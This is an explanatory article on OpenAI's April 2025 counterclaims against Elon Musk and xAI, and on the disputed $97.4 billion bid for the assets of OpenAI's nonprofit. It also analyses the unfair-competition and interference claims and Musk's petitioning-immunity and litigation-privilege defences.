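# OpenAI's counterclaims against Elon Musk in Musk v. Altman

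## The lawsuit and the restructuring behind the counterclaims

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed two counterclaims (claims by a defendant against the plaintiff in the same lawsuit) against Elon Musk, one of its founders, and xAI, his rival AI company. OpenAI (2025) accused them of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships, in both cases by making a "sham bid" for the assets of its nonprofit parent two months earlier. Musk was already suing OpenAI in federal court, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the counterclaims put his own conduct before the judge too. OpenAI needed to finish a corporate restructuring at the time, and Musk was trying to stop it.

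### From a charity to two lawsuits

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, proposed an AI lab to Musk. The lab would try to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, before Google did. Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched it that December as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit. Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI had only charitable and educational purposes, could not operate for anyone's private gain, and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" where applicable.

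Musk co-chaired the board with Altman. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who joined his lawsuit as a plaintiff, say in their *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) that he had contributed more than $44 million in cash by September 2020. That is consistent with OpenAI's post about its structure (2024), which reports $137 million in total cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. OpenAI also says he had pledged $1 billion and gave far less.

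Both sides cite many of the same emails in their accounts of 2017. By then the founders expected computing costs to reach billions of dollars a year, more than donors were likely to give. OpenAI alleges that all of them, including Musk, wanted a for-profit company, and that Musk demanded to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and control of the board. It says that when the others refused, he proposed absorbing OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Musk and Zilis allege that Altman and Brockman pushed for profit and that Musk only "briefly toyed" with the Tesla idea, as a way to fund the charity. On 20 September 2017 Musk told his co-founders to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Musk describes this as a donor's ultimatum, and says Altman responded that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI attributes the message to Musk's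 anger that he could not have control. Musk left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI, L.P., controlled by the nonprofit's board. It was called "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn returns only up to a fixed limit, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI says that Musk knew of the subsidiary in advance, turned down equity in it and raised no objection. Musk and Zilis argue that the cap meant little. They allege, on information and belief, that it was 100 times the sum invested, so on $21.9 billion of funding the business would have to earn about $2.2 trillion before the nonprofit received more than a nominal share.

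Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and announced it that July. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. According to OpenAI, his main claim was that its certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange and a blog post together formed a binding "Founding Agreement" that required OpenAI to publish its technology and not license it to Microsoft. He dropped the suit on 11 June, the day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it. Scarcella reported in *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024) that Musk's lawyers gave no reason. They withdrew the suit "without prejudice", which left him free to sue again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024).

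Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, in federal court and with new lawyers, Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen of Toberoff & Associates. This time he alleged fraud and racketeering (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*). In October, OpenAI's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, saying the complaint still contained the "carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'" (Fortune, 2024). Musk's amended complaint of 14 November 2024 expanded the case to twenty-six claims over 107 pages, with xAI and Zilis as additional plaintiffs and Microsoft among the defendants.

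### The restructuring, as each side described it

By then OpenAI's board was considering restructuring again. Musk and Zilis called the plan the "wholescale conversion" of OpenAI, Inc. into a for-profit entity, the last step in its change "from tax-exempt charity to a $157 billion for-profit". They alleged that Altman and his partners had moved the charity's staff, inventions and goodwill into companies in which they and Microsoft held stakes, and were about to make the arrangement permanent.

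OpenAI published its own account of the restructuring on 27 December 2024, six weeks after that complaint. The capped-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose, and would issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would continue to exist and would exchange its interest in the subsidiary for shares in the new corporation, with independent financial advisers setting the value. In the counterclaims, OpenAI called Musk's claims of a conversion false and said the nonprofit would be among the best-resourced in history.

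OpenAI said it was restructuring for financial reasons. Its competitors could offer investors and staff conventional equity, while it could offer only capped profit interests, which were unfamiliar to most people. It said investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that let them out of some commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. Engadget's *OpenAI files countersuit against Elon Musk's 'bad faith' attacks* put the possible loss at up to $10 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

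Musk's word "conversion" was wrong about the legal entity, because OpenAI, Inc. would have stayed a nonprofit under the December plan, as OpenAI said. The word was more accurate about who would run OpenAI. The nonprofit's board had governed the business since 2019, but under the plan the public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, interpreted this as an ordinary company beside an entirely separate philanthropy, with no explicit link to AI safety. The new corporate form does not secure the mission by itself either. The law requires only that the directors of such a company "balance" its mission against its profits, as The News International reported that December.

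Less than four weeks after filing the counterclaims, OpenAI revised its plan. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided that the nonprofit would keep control of the public benefit corporation and also be a large shareholder in it, and it announced the decision on 5 May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The counterclaims therefore concern a bid that Musk made against the December 2024 plan, which OpenAI never carried out. In an April 2026 court filing, OpenAI (2026) called the recapitalization it eventually pursued "substantially different".

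### The injunction ruling of March 2025

On 29 November 2024, Musk asked the court to stop the restructuring with a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party while a case is pending. To get one, a plaintiff must show that he will probably win, that he will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours him and that the order serves the public interest. Courts in the western United States accept "serious questions" about the merits in place of likely success if the balance of hardship tips sharply in the plaintiff's favour.

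Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on 4 February 2025 and was sceptical. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* quoted her telling Toberoff that his wording "would effectively have me running the business". She also asked why Musk had given so much money without a written contract. Toberoff answered that the relationship between Musk and Altman was "built on trust" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). The judge said that was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake".

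She denied the whole motion on 4 March, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Three of Musk's four requests failed without much difficulty:

- He and xAI wanted to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from making investors promise not to fund competitors. Their main evidence was three newspaper articles, which the judge treated as hearsay of little weight. They had no statement from any investor, Altman denied the charge in a sworn declaration, and xAI had itself raised more than $11 billion.
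- They wanted an end to overlapping board seats between Microsoft and OpenAI. Both people concerned had left OpenAI's board before Musk raised the claim.
- Musk and Zilis wanted to halt transactions in which OpenAI's directors had a personal interest. California law reserves that claim for certain people, including current members of the nonprofit, and neither of them was one any longer.

The remaining request, to block the restructuring, was a closer call. It depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. There was no contract or deed of gift, only emails and social media posts. Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had solicited the donations on those terms. But there was also evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI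 into a for-profit. She called the question "a toss-up", which did not meet the standard of probable success.

If Musk had met that requirement, he would have largely satisfied the rest of the test. The judge wrote that if a trust existed, the public interest would favour preventing its breach and the balance of hardship would "certainly" tip towards the plaintiffs. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion does irreparable harm. The bid reached OpenAI's board six days after the hearing. She wrote in a footnote that it undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm but that she did not need to consider it, so the bid was not a ground for the ruling. O'Brien and Ortutay reported only the first part of that remark.

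OpenAI won the motion but not the argument about the charity. It said afterwards that the case "has always been about competition". Toberoff said he was pleased that the judge had offered an expedited trial on the core claims. Five weeks later, OpenAI filed its counterclaims.

### What OpenAI filed, and at what stage

Under federal procedure, a counterclaim is compulsory if it arises out of the same transaction or occurrence as the plaintiff's claim. A defendant who leaves a compulsory counterclaim out of the answer generally loses the right to sue on it later. OpenAI said the Oakland court was the proper venue because its counterclaims were compulsory, and it relied on their connection to Musk's claims to establish the court's jurisdiction. Both counterclaims rest on California law, but a federal court can hear state-law claims that form part of the same case as a federal claim.

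Musk's lawsuit concerns promises that he dates to 2015 and the years after, while the bid came in February 2025. The restructuring is the main connection between them. Musk was asking the court to stop it, and OpenAI alleges that he made the bid to disrupt it.

Three OpenAI entities brought the counterclaims. OpenAI, Inc. is the nonprofit whose assets Musk offered to buy. OpenAI OpCo, LLC is the 2019 capped-profit company, since renamed, and OpenAI Global, LLC is a further subsidiary in which, according to Musk and Zilis, Microsoft is a member. The counterclaims name only Musk and X.AI Corp., xAI's legal name. Altman and Brockman are defendants in Musk's lawsuit but did not bring counterclaims, and OpenAI made no claim against Zilis. Morrison & Foerster of San Francisco, with Jordan Eth as first-named lawyer, and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz of New York, with William Savitt, signed for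 OpenAI. Toberoff continued to represent Musk and xAI. By April 2026, *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* listed Steven Molo and two colleagues from the New York firm MoloLamken alongside Toberoff as Musk's lawyers.

A civil claim of this kind can pass through five stages, and a claim that succeeds at one may fail at the next:

1. **Pleading.** Each side sets out its allegations and answers the other's. Nobody has yet tested any of them. OpenAI pleaded its own acts from knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", the usual formula for what a party believes but cannot yet vouch for.
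2. **Motion to dismiss.** The opposing party asks the judge to end the claim because, even if the facts alleged are true, the law gives no remedy.
3. **Discovery.** The parties obtain documents from each other and question witnesses under oath.
4. **Summary judgment.** The judge can decide a claim without trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter.
5. **Trial.** A jury or judge hears the evidence and decides what happened.

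Three weeks after OpenAI filed its counterclaims, the court ruled on the motions to dismiss Musk's own claims. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed his claim of an express contract because emails did not amount to one, but let him proceed with the claim that the parties' conduct implied a contract. She dismissed the false-advertising claim because Musk had helped to write the public statement he complained of. She let his fraud claim proceed. In March she had considered whether he would probably prove a binding promise, but at this stage he only had to adequately allege a false one. OpenAI objected that he had sued too late, but she said she could not determine that on the record before her. A year later, after a trial on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, an advisory jury found that Musk had brought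 those claims too late, and she accepted the finding, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

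## The alleged harassment campaign and the disputed $97.4 billion bid

In the counterclaims, OpenAI presents the bid as the latest step in a campaign Musk had waged against it since March 2023. Its two legal claims concern only the bid, and it uses the earlier acts to argue that he had a motive and would do something similar again.

### The alleged campaign, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI says the campaign began in the month Musk incorporated xAI without announcing it. Days later, he warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and publicly supported a six-month moratorium on AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI alleges that the pause would have stalled its progress while everyone else, especially Musk, caught up.

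A few weeks later, Musk's personal lawyer demanded OpenAI's confidential records. He said that Musk, as a former donor and director, wanted to be sure Microsoft was not exploiting or corrupting the organisation. When OpenAI asked for the customary limits on how Musk could use the documents, the lawyer allegedly replied that it would "regret this conversation". In May 2023, two weeks after getting access, Musk criticised OpenAI on television and hinted that its partnership with Microsoft was improper. He did not announce xAI until 12 July. A donor could reasonably ask about Microsoft, but OpenAI might have refused to open its files to Musk had it known that he owned a new rival.

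On 21 November 2023, the day OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, Musk posted a link on X to a letter, purportedly from disgruntled employees, that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. OpenAI says people widely recognised the letter as a hoax. Musk commented that the concerns seemed "worth investigating". In other posts to his more than 200 million followers, he called OpenAI "evil", "a lie" and a "total scam".

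OpenAI also counts the state lawsuit of February 2024 as harassment, because Musk withdrew it at the last minute, after both sides had filed their arguments. When Musk sued again in federal court, Toberoff told the press the old suit was a "Goldfish" and the new one a "Great White".

Around that time, according to OpenAI, Musk began writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. The Wall Street Journal's *Unsolicited offer complicates Sam Altman's plans to convert OpenAI*, which broke the news of the bid, mentions a letter of 7 January 2025 in which Toberoff asked both offices to open up bidding. OpenAI says Toberoff was demanding, without legal basis, an auction that would benefit Musk and his associates. In May 2025 Musk's lawyers answered that such letters were "lawful, justified, and protected", according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss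 OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025).

The last item before the bid is Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025. Musk publicly questioned its viability. OpenAI alleges that he also privately urged "any investor who would listen" to stay out, but it names no investor and cites no document, which makes this one of the weakest items on the list. Musk's posts and lawsuits are public, and the parties dispute his motives for them.

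### The offer and its rejection

On 10 February 2025, six days after the injunction hearing, Toberoff (2025) emailed a letter of intent to the ten directors of OpenAI, Inc., including Altman. He wrote on behalf of xAI, Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management, Eight Partners VC and unnamed "others". They proposed to buy "all assets" of the nonprofit. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* took this to include control of the for-profit business and all profits above the investors' caps.

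The main terms were these:

- The buyers would pay $97.375 billion. They expected to pay all of it in cash, and closing the deal would not depend on loans from third parties, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- The offer would remain open until 10 May, and the buyers wanted access to OpenAI, Inc.'s facilities, books and records, according to Mathews (2025), in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*.
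- The price could change after the buyers had examined the business, as Firstpost's *Elon Musk sets OpenAI acquisition deadline for May 10* (2025) noted.

Toberoff also distributed a press statement in which the investors said they wanted to "reestablish OpenAI as a safety-focused, open-source force for good", according to Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI after a deal.

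Less than an hour after the Journal published its story, Altman refused on X and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead (The Hill's *Sam Altman says 'no thank you' to Musk-led group's bid*). He told CNBC that Musk was probably trying to "slow down a competitor" (Fortune, 2025). The board unanimously rejected Musk's bid on 14 February. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition" in a statement (Fortune, 2025).

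OpenAI says it saw at once that the bid was a feint, but that its board still had to treat it as an offer. The directors commissioned legal and financial analyses and heard briefings from senior employees. OpenAI counts the cost of that work among its losses.

### Was the bid a "sham"?

OpenAI calls the offer a "sham bid", meaning that Musk and xAI made it to disrupt OpenAI's business and only pretended to want the assets. Whether the bid was a sham depends on what the buyers would have done if the board had accepted. A bid can be hostile, too low or badly prepared and still be genuine. OpenAI had no direct evidence of the buyers' intentions when it filed the counterclaims, so it argued from the circumstances.

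Toberoff's letter included no evidence that the buyers had nearly $100 billion. This is a serious gap because the offer was in cash and did not depend on loans, so the buyers would have had to find the money themselves. But the letter was an opening proposal that would not expire for three months, and they could have meant to raise the funds in that time.

The only contribution OpenAI specifies is $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. Ron Baron, a longtime investor in Musk's companies, said on CNBC that he had committed it. He first said the money was his own, although the letter named his firm as a buyer, and he admitted that he had done very little work on the bid. According to OpenAI, he also suggested that the point of the bid, as someone had pitched it to him, was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI. This is the best evidence in the pleading, because it comes from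 one of the backers and concerns the purpose of the bid, but it is still thin. OpenAI quotes only a few of his words and infers that Musk made the pitch. "Discovery" could also loosely mean the inspection that any buyer would want.

OpenAI complained that none of the investors had done due diligence (the examination of a business before buying it), but this proves little, because outsiders cannot inspect a private company's books until it lets them in. Toberoff's statement that the price rested partly on OpenAI's financial "projections" is harder to explain, because OpenAI says it had never published any or given them to Musk or the named investors. Kowatek's *Elon Musk's full offer letter to buy OpenAI reveals five key details* called the buyers' request for access normal for a deal of this size, but noted that access could show xAI a competitor's sensitive information and give the buyers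 a reason to withdraw.

OpenAI says the price is a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, which is part of a science fiction series that OpenAI calls Musk's favourite. It cites an opinion column in The Guardian. The offer was $97.375 billion, which matches the name only after rounding, and a real buyer could also include such a reference in a price.

OpenAI has a stronger argument about the publicity. It alleges that Toberoff gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board, to cause as much disruption as possible. Toberoff was also Musk's lawyer in the lawsuit, so OpenAI is suing Musk and xAI partly over what their own litigation counsel did. Musk's lawyers argued that such communications were protected. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August 2025 that promoting the bid in the media was too far removed from courtroom advocacy, as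 Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) reported. She did not decide whether the bid was genuine. Hostile bidders also have a reason to go public other than causing disruption, since a board can easily ignore a private letter.

Finally, OpenAI points to the timing of the bid. In February, the board was considering the restructuring and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI was also negotiating a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank at a $300 billion valuation, according to Marketing AI Institute. That made it a good time to disrupt OpenAI, but a real buyer would also have had reason to act then, before the nonprofit exchanged its interest for shares.

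### The offer to withdraw

Musk's side maintained throughout that the bid was real. When OpenAI filed the counterclaims on 9 April 2025, Musk's lawyers told Reuters that OpenAI would have seen the bid was serious if it had considered it properly. According to Engadget, Toberoff added that it was "telling" that "having to pay fair market value for OpenAI's assets" would interfere with the company's plans.

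On 12 February, two days after Musk made the bid, his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI's board agreed to "take the 'for sale' sign off its assets" by halting the conversion. Otherwise, they wrote, "the charity must be compensated by what an arms-length buyer will pay", meaning a buyer with no ties to the seller (Malay Mail (2025)).

Musk's offer to withdraw the bid is useful evidence for OpenAI's case, because a buyer does not usually offer to give up a purchase on the condition that nobody else gets it either. In return, Musk asked for the same thing he was seeking from the court in his injunction motion, so the bid looks like a second way to stop the restructuring.

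Musk's lawyers could reply that he consistently wanted the charity to keep its assets, or to get the market price if it parted with them. On that view, the bid was conditional but genuine, and he would have bought the assets if OpenAI had accepted. Toberoff made a similar argument on the day of the bid, saying that if the board was set on becoming fully for-profit, it was "vital that the charity be fairly compensated", according to Value the Markets' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*.

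Musk's offer to withdraw the bid establishes that he was using it to influence the restructuring, but not that he would have refused to pay. The offer also makes it harder to say that he hid his aim, because his lawyers disclosed it in a public filing within two days of making the bid.

OpenAI also told the court that Musk's bid to buy the charity's assets contradicted his argument in the lawsuit that those assets could not pass into private hands (Silicon Republic's *Musk says he'll withdraw OpenAI bid if it doesn't go private* (2025)).

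### How the bid could set a floor

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would receive more shares in the new corporation if its interest in the business was worth more, leaving fewer for everyone else.

If the whole company were worth $300 billion and OpenAI's advisers valued the nonprofit's interest at $30 billion (a figure chosen only for illustration), the nonprofit would receive 10% of the shares, leaving 90% for Microsoft, employees and other investors. At Musk's price, the nonprofit would receive 97.375 ÷ 300, or about 32.5%, leaving 67.5%. Every other holder's stake would be a quarter smaller than under the $30 billion valuation. The bid equaled 62% of OpenAI's late-2024 valuation of $157 billion. *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan* made a similar comparison and noted that a higher price for the nonprofit could dilute new investors.

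Musk's offer did not bind the advisers, but it could set a minimum price, because a charity's directors would struggle to justify accepting less than a public cash offer, especially with two attorneys general watching. Toberoff also announced that the group would match or exceed any higher bid.

OpenAI called the bid an artificial price from people who had no part in its valuation process. It said the bid had already caused confusion and might raise its cost of capital. Musk's side saw the same pressure on the price as protecting the charity from insiders who wanted its assets cheaply. Which description is right depends largely on whether the buyers would have paid. The offer was real evidence of market value only if they would have, and in that case it is hard to see why OpenAI should be compensated for having to take it into account.

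OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, OpenAI was by then valued at $500 billion, Microsoft received 27%, and the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI put the nonprofit's stake at about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion. That is about $33 billion more than Musk had offered, though in shares, not cash. It is a smaller share of the company than the 32.5% his price implied at the $300 billion valuation, at which a 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion. The comparison is rough because Musk was offering to buy control, which the nonprofit did not give up. It is also unclear from these figures whether his bid raised the stake.

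### Evidence after the pleading

In an August 2025 court filing, OpenAI disclosed that Musk had said under oath that he had discussed the bid and its possible financing with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (CTV News). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter. OpenAI asked the court to make Meta hand over its documents about the bid, and Meta objected that OpenAI should get them from those who had joined the bid, as Metz and Wagner reported.

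Musk's lawyers said OpenAI already had the relevant papers from Musk and xAI. According to OpenAI, they also attributed the lack of documents to the bidders communicating mainly by speaking to one another. OpenAI replied that it therefore needed to question Musk, an xAI representative and the other bidders under oath (Malay Mail, 2025). So little paperwork for an offer of nearly $100 billion is unusual enough to support OpenAI's suspicion, but does not prove it. A magistrate judge ruled that further discovery on the offer and on Meta's role would have to wait (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 29 August 2025).

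Some of Musk's messages with Zuckerberg became public the following March. On 3 February 2025, Musk texted Zuckerberg to ask whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", according to *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026). Zuckerberg offered to talk, and Musk suggested calling the next day. Musk's lawyers called the exchanges "tangential and prejudicial" and wanted to keep them out of the trial.

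The texts weaken part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI had alleged that Musk turned to the bid immediately after the hearing of 4 February, but he was already looking for partners the day before. He was also asking one of the few people rich enough to contribute substantially. A genuine buyer would do that, although a famous partner would also have made a bluff more convincing. However, his message was about acquiring OpenAI's intellectual property, and in the lines made public he did not mention getting the charity a fair price.

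On 30 April 2026, at the trial of Musk's own claims, one of Musk's lawyers asked Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, about the bid. Birchall said that Altman had been on both sides of the negotiation over the nonprofit's assets, and that the group had wanted to "create a market bid" for California's attorney general to consider. According to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers then sent the jury out and questioned Birchall herself. He said he had called the prospective investors and given them only the headline price, which he had got from the legal team, not from Musk. He could not recall anyone but Toberoff producing an analysis behind the figure, and did not remember discussing the bid with Musk at all. The judge told him he was "not very convincing today" and wondered how he could have helped to raise such a sum and remember so little.

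Birchall's answers would have helped both sides. The calls to investors suggest a real attempt to assemble a group, and he insisted that the bid was strictly a business deal. But he said its purpose was to influence the valuation, which is close to what OpenAI alleges, and the price apparently came from Musk's lawyers. Toberoff admitted, after a silence, that he had written the note that prompted the question.

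The next day Gonzalez Rogers said she would strike the testimony because Birchall had no personal knowledge of the bid (Swift, 2026, *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*). She told Toberoff that it had been a "waste of time" (Atkins, 2026, *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*).

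## The two legal claims and the defence of protected speech

OpenAI set out its two claims in the last 26 paragraphs of the counterclaims. Both concern the bid and the publicity Toberoff gave it, but they differ in what OpenAI must prove and what it can win. Musk's lawyers first responded that the First Amendment and California law protected the conduct OpenAI was suing over.

### Unfair competition

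California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Any one of the three is enough, so a practice can violate the UCL without breaking another statute. OpenAI alleged that the bid was unfair and fraudulent, but not that it was unlawful.

"Unfair" has a narrow meaning when one competitor sues another. The California Supreme Court defined it in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), after phone sellers complained that a network operator was selling handsets below cost to win subscribers. To keep judges from punishing hard competition merely because they disliked it, the court required conduct that threatens an early-stage ("incipient") antitrust violation, violates the policy or spirit of antitrust law because its effects are comparable to those of a violation,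 or otherwise significantly threatens or harms competition, not just one competitor.

OpenAI's lawyers borrowed the language of that test. They alleged that Musk and xAI wanted to make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and so strengthen their own position in the "nascent" market for AI technology. They called this an incipient violation of "federal and/or California antitrust law", but did not say which antitrust rule the bid might eventually have broken. They also explained the harm to OpenAI much better than the harm to competition. In his own complaint, Musk had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of having a monopoly in generative AI, "or near so", which OpenAI denied. Musk could argue that, if he was right, slowing OpenAI down might have increased competition.

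A practice is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. OpenAI alleged that the bid misled the public about what Musk and xAI really wanted. OpenAI does not have to prove every element of ordinary fraud, but it may have trouble showing reliance. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff suing over a misrepresentation must have relied on it, and OpenAI says it recognised at once that the bid was a feint. Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether a business can sue because a competitor misled other people, and OpenAI needs the court to accept that it can.

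Since 2004, a private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice. OpenAI cited the cost of evaluating the bid as its loss, but gave no figures. Its advisers' fees are easier to count as a loss than its employees' time, since it would presumably have paid its employees anyway.

Even if OpenAI won, it would probably not recover those costs under the UCL. A private plaintiff can get an injunction and restitution, but not damages, and restitution only restores money or property that belonged to the plaintiff. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company said it had lost a commission because a rival won a South Korean radar contract through bribery. The California Supreme Court held that the company could not recover the commission under the UCL because it had never owned that money. OpenAI's money went to its advisers and staff, so it is hard to see what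 Musk or xAI could give back, and the UCL claim is in practice a request for an injunction.

### Interference with business relationships

To get damages, OpenAI needs its other claim, for interference with prospective economic advantage. This claim covers deliberately disrupting someone's likely business relationships through conduct that is wrongful in itself. No contract is required, but the relationship must be likely to bring the plaintiff an economic benefit.

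| What OpenAI must prove | What OpenAI alleged |
|---|---|
| It had relationships that would probably have benefited it | It had such relationships with investors, employees and customers |
| Musk and xAI knew of them | They knew of the relationships and the likely benefits |
| They meant to disrupt the relationships, or knew that disruption was substantially certain | They designed the bid to cause disruption |
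| Their conduct was wrongful apart from the interference | The bid violated the UCL |
| Disruption followed | The relationships became "more costly and burdensome" |
| OpenAI suffered economic harm as a result | It suffered damages in an amount it would prove at trial |

The allegation about investors is the strongest on relationships and knowledge, because OpenAI was raising money when Toberoff sent the letter and says Musk knew this. The allegation is weaker on harm. OpenAI said only that the bid "may ultimately raise" its cost of capital, and did not identify an investor who had withdrawn or demanded better terms because of the bid.

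OpenAI has less to support its allegations about employees and customers. It argued that its staff would fear a Musk takeover because he had fired more than 6,000 people, about 80% of the workforce, within six months of buying Twitter. But it alleged the actual disruption only "on information and belief", which is odd because OpenAI was better placed than anyone to find out whether employees had left or customers had cancelled because of the bid.

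The requirement of a separate wrong comes from *Della Penna v. Toyota* (1995), in which the California Supreme Court recognised that competing businesses routinely disrupt each other's prospects. The plaintiff must therefore show that the defendant's conduct broke some legal rule other than the rule against interference. The only such wrong OpenAI pleaded was the UCL violation. If the bid was neither unfair nor fraudulent under the UCL, the interference claim fails too, unless OpenAI can amend it to allege another wrong. The UCL claim does not depend on the interference claim, because OpenAI could show an unfair practice and the cost of responding to it without proving that any investor, employee or customer relationship had suffered.

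The link between the claims also helps OpenAI by letting it use a UCL violation to seek damages that the UCL does not provide. OpenAI also asked for punitive damages, alleging "malice, oppression, and fraud". Under California law, it would have to prove at least one of those by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil standard.

### Why OpenAI pleaded the campaign

OpenAI used the alleged harassment campaign mainly to justify an injunction and did not bring a separate claim for harassment. A past act can support an injunction only if the defendant is likely to do something similar again. OpenAI's board had rejected the bid almost two months before OpenAI sued, so OpenAI alleged a "substantial probability" that the conduct would recur. As evidence, it cited Musk's call for a moratorium, his demand for records, his public attacks and the lawsuit he had dropped.

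OpenAI repeated most of that list in the interference claim but left out the public attacks. Neither list includes Musk's letters to the attorneys general.

Signing an open letter, suing and criticising a company are different from making a $97 billion offer, so those parts of the campaign may show hostility without showing that another fake offer is likely. OpenAI also asked for very broad orders against "any further unfair or fraudulent business practices" and any further interference with its economic relationships. The federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. An order that stopped Musk from criticising OpenAI or writing to regulators would raise serious First Amendment problems. A ban on another offer without money behind it would be easier to defend.

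### Musk's two protections

Musk's lawyers filed a motion to dismiss the counterclaims in early May 2025, and MLex reported it on 8 May. They relied on one protection from the US Constitution and one from California law. They asked the judge to postpone the counterclaims if the court did not dismiss them.

The constitutional protection is petitioning immunity, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. It protects people from liability for asking courts or government to act, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. In *Noerr*, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would damage the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that they did not violate antitrust law, because they were trying to influence government. Courts later extended the immunity to lawsuits and to claims outside antitrust law. In *Sosa v. DirecTV* (2006), the federal appeals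 court for the western states applied it to letters threatening to sue.

The immunity fits Musk's letters to the attorneys general well. It is harder to apply to the bid, which Toberoff addressed to the directors of a private nonprofit. Musk could argue that the bid was part of a wider effort to influence the attorneys general, who were examining the restructuring, and that *Noerr* also involved publicity. Birchall's later testimony about the bid's purpose would have helped that argument, but the judge said she would strike the testimony. Still, an offer to buy assets does not become a petition just because an official may notice it.

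Petitioning immunity does not cover "sham" petitions, but "sham" has a different meaning there than in OpenAI's phrase "sham bid". Under *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), a lawsuit is a sham if it is so baseless that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, and if the person bringing it wants to hurt a competitor through the process of litigation, whatever the result. By "sham bid", OpenAI means that the buyers did not want the assets, which it could prove without showing that any petition was baseless. If the bid was not a petition, petitioning immunity does not cover it and OpenAI does not need the exception.

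Musk's other protection was the litigation privilege in section 47(b) of California's Civil Code, which bars most civil claims based on communications connected with a court case. Under *Silberg v. Anderson* (1990), the privilege covers communications by litigants or other authorised participants in a judicial proceeding, if the communications serve the aims of the case and have some connection or logical relation to it. It can also cover communications outside the courtroom, and it applies even if the speaker was malicious. It is meant to let people use the courts without fear of being sued over what they say there.

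This argument was more plausible than it would be for an ordinary bid because Toberoff was Musk's lawyer in the case. The privilege almost certainly bars a claim for damages over the court filing in which Musk offered to withdraw the bid. But a commercial offer doesn't become part of a lawsuit just because someone sends it during the lawsuit and hopes it will help him win.

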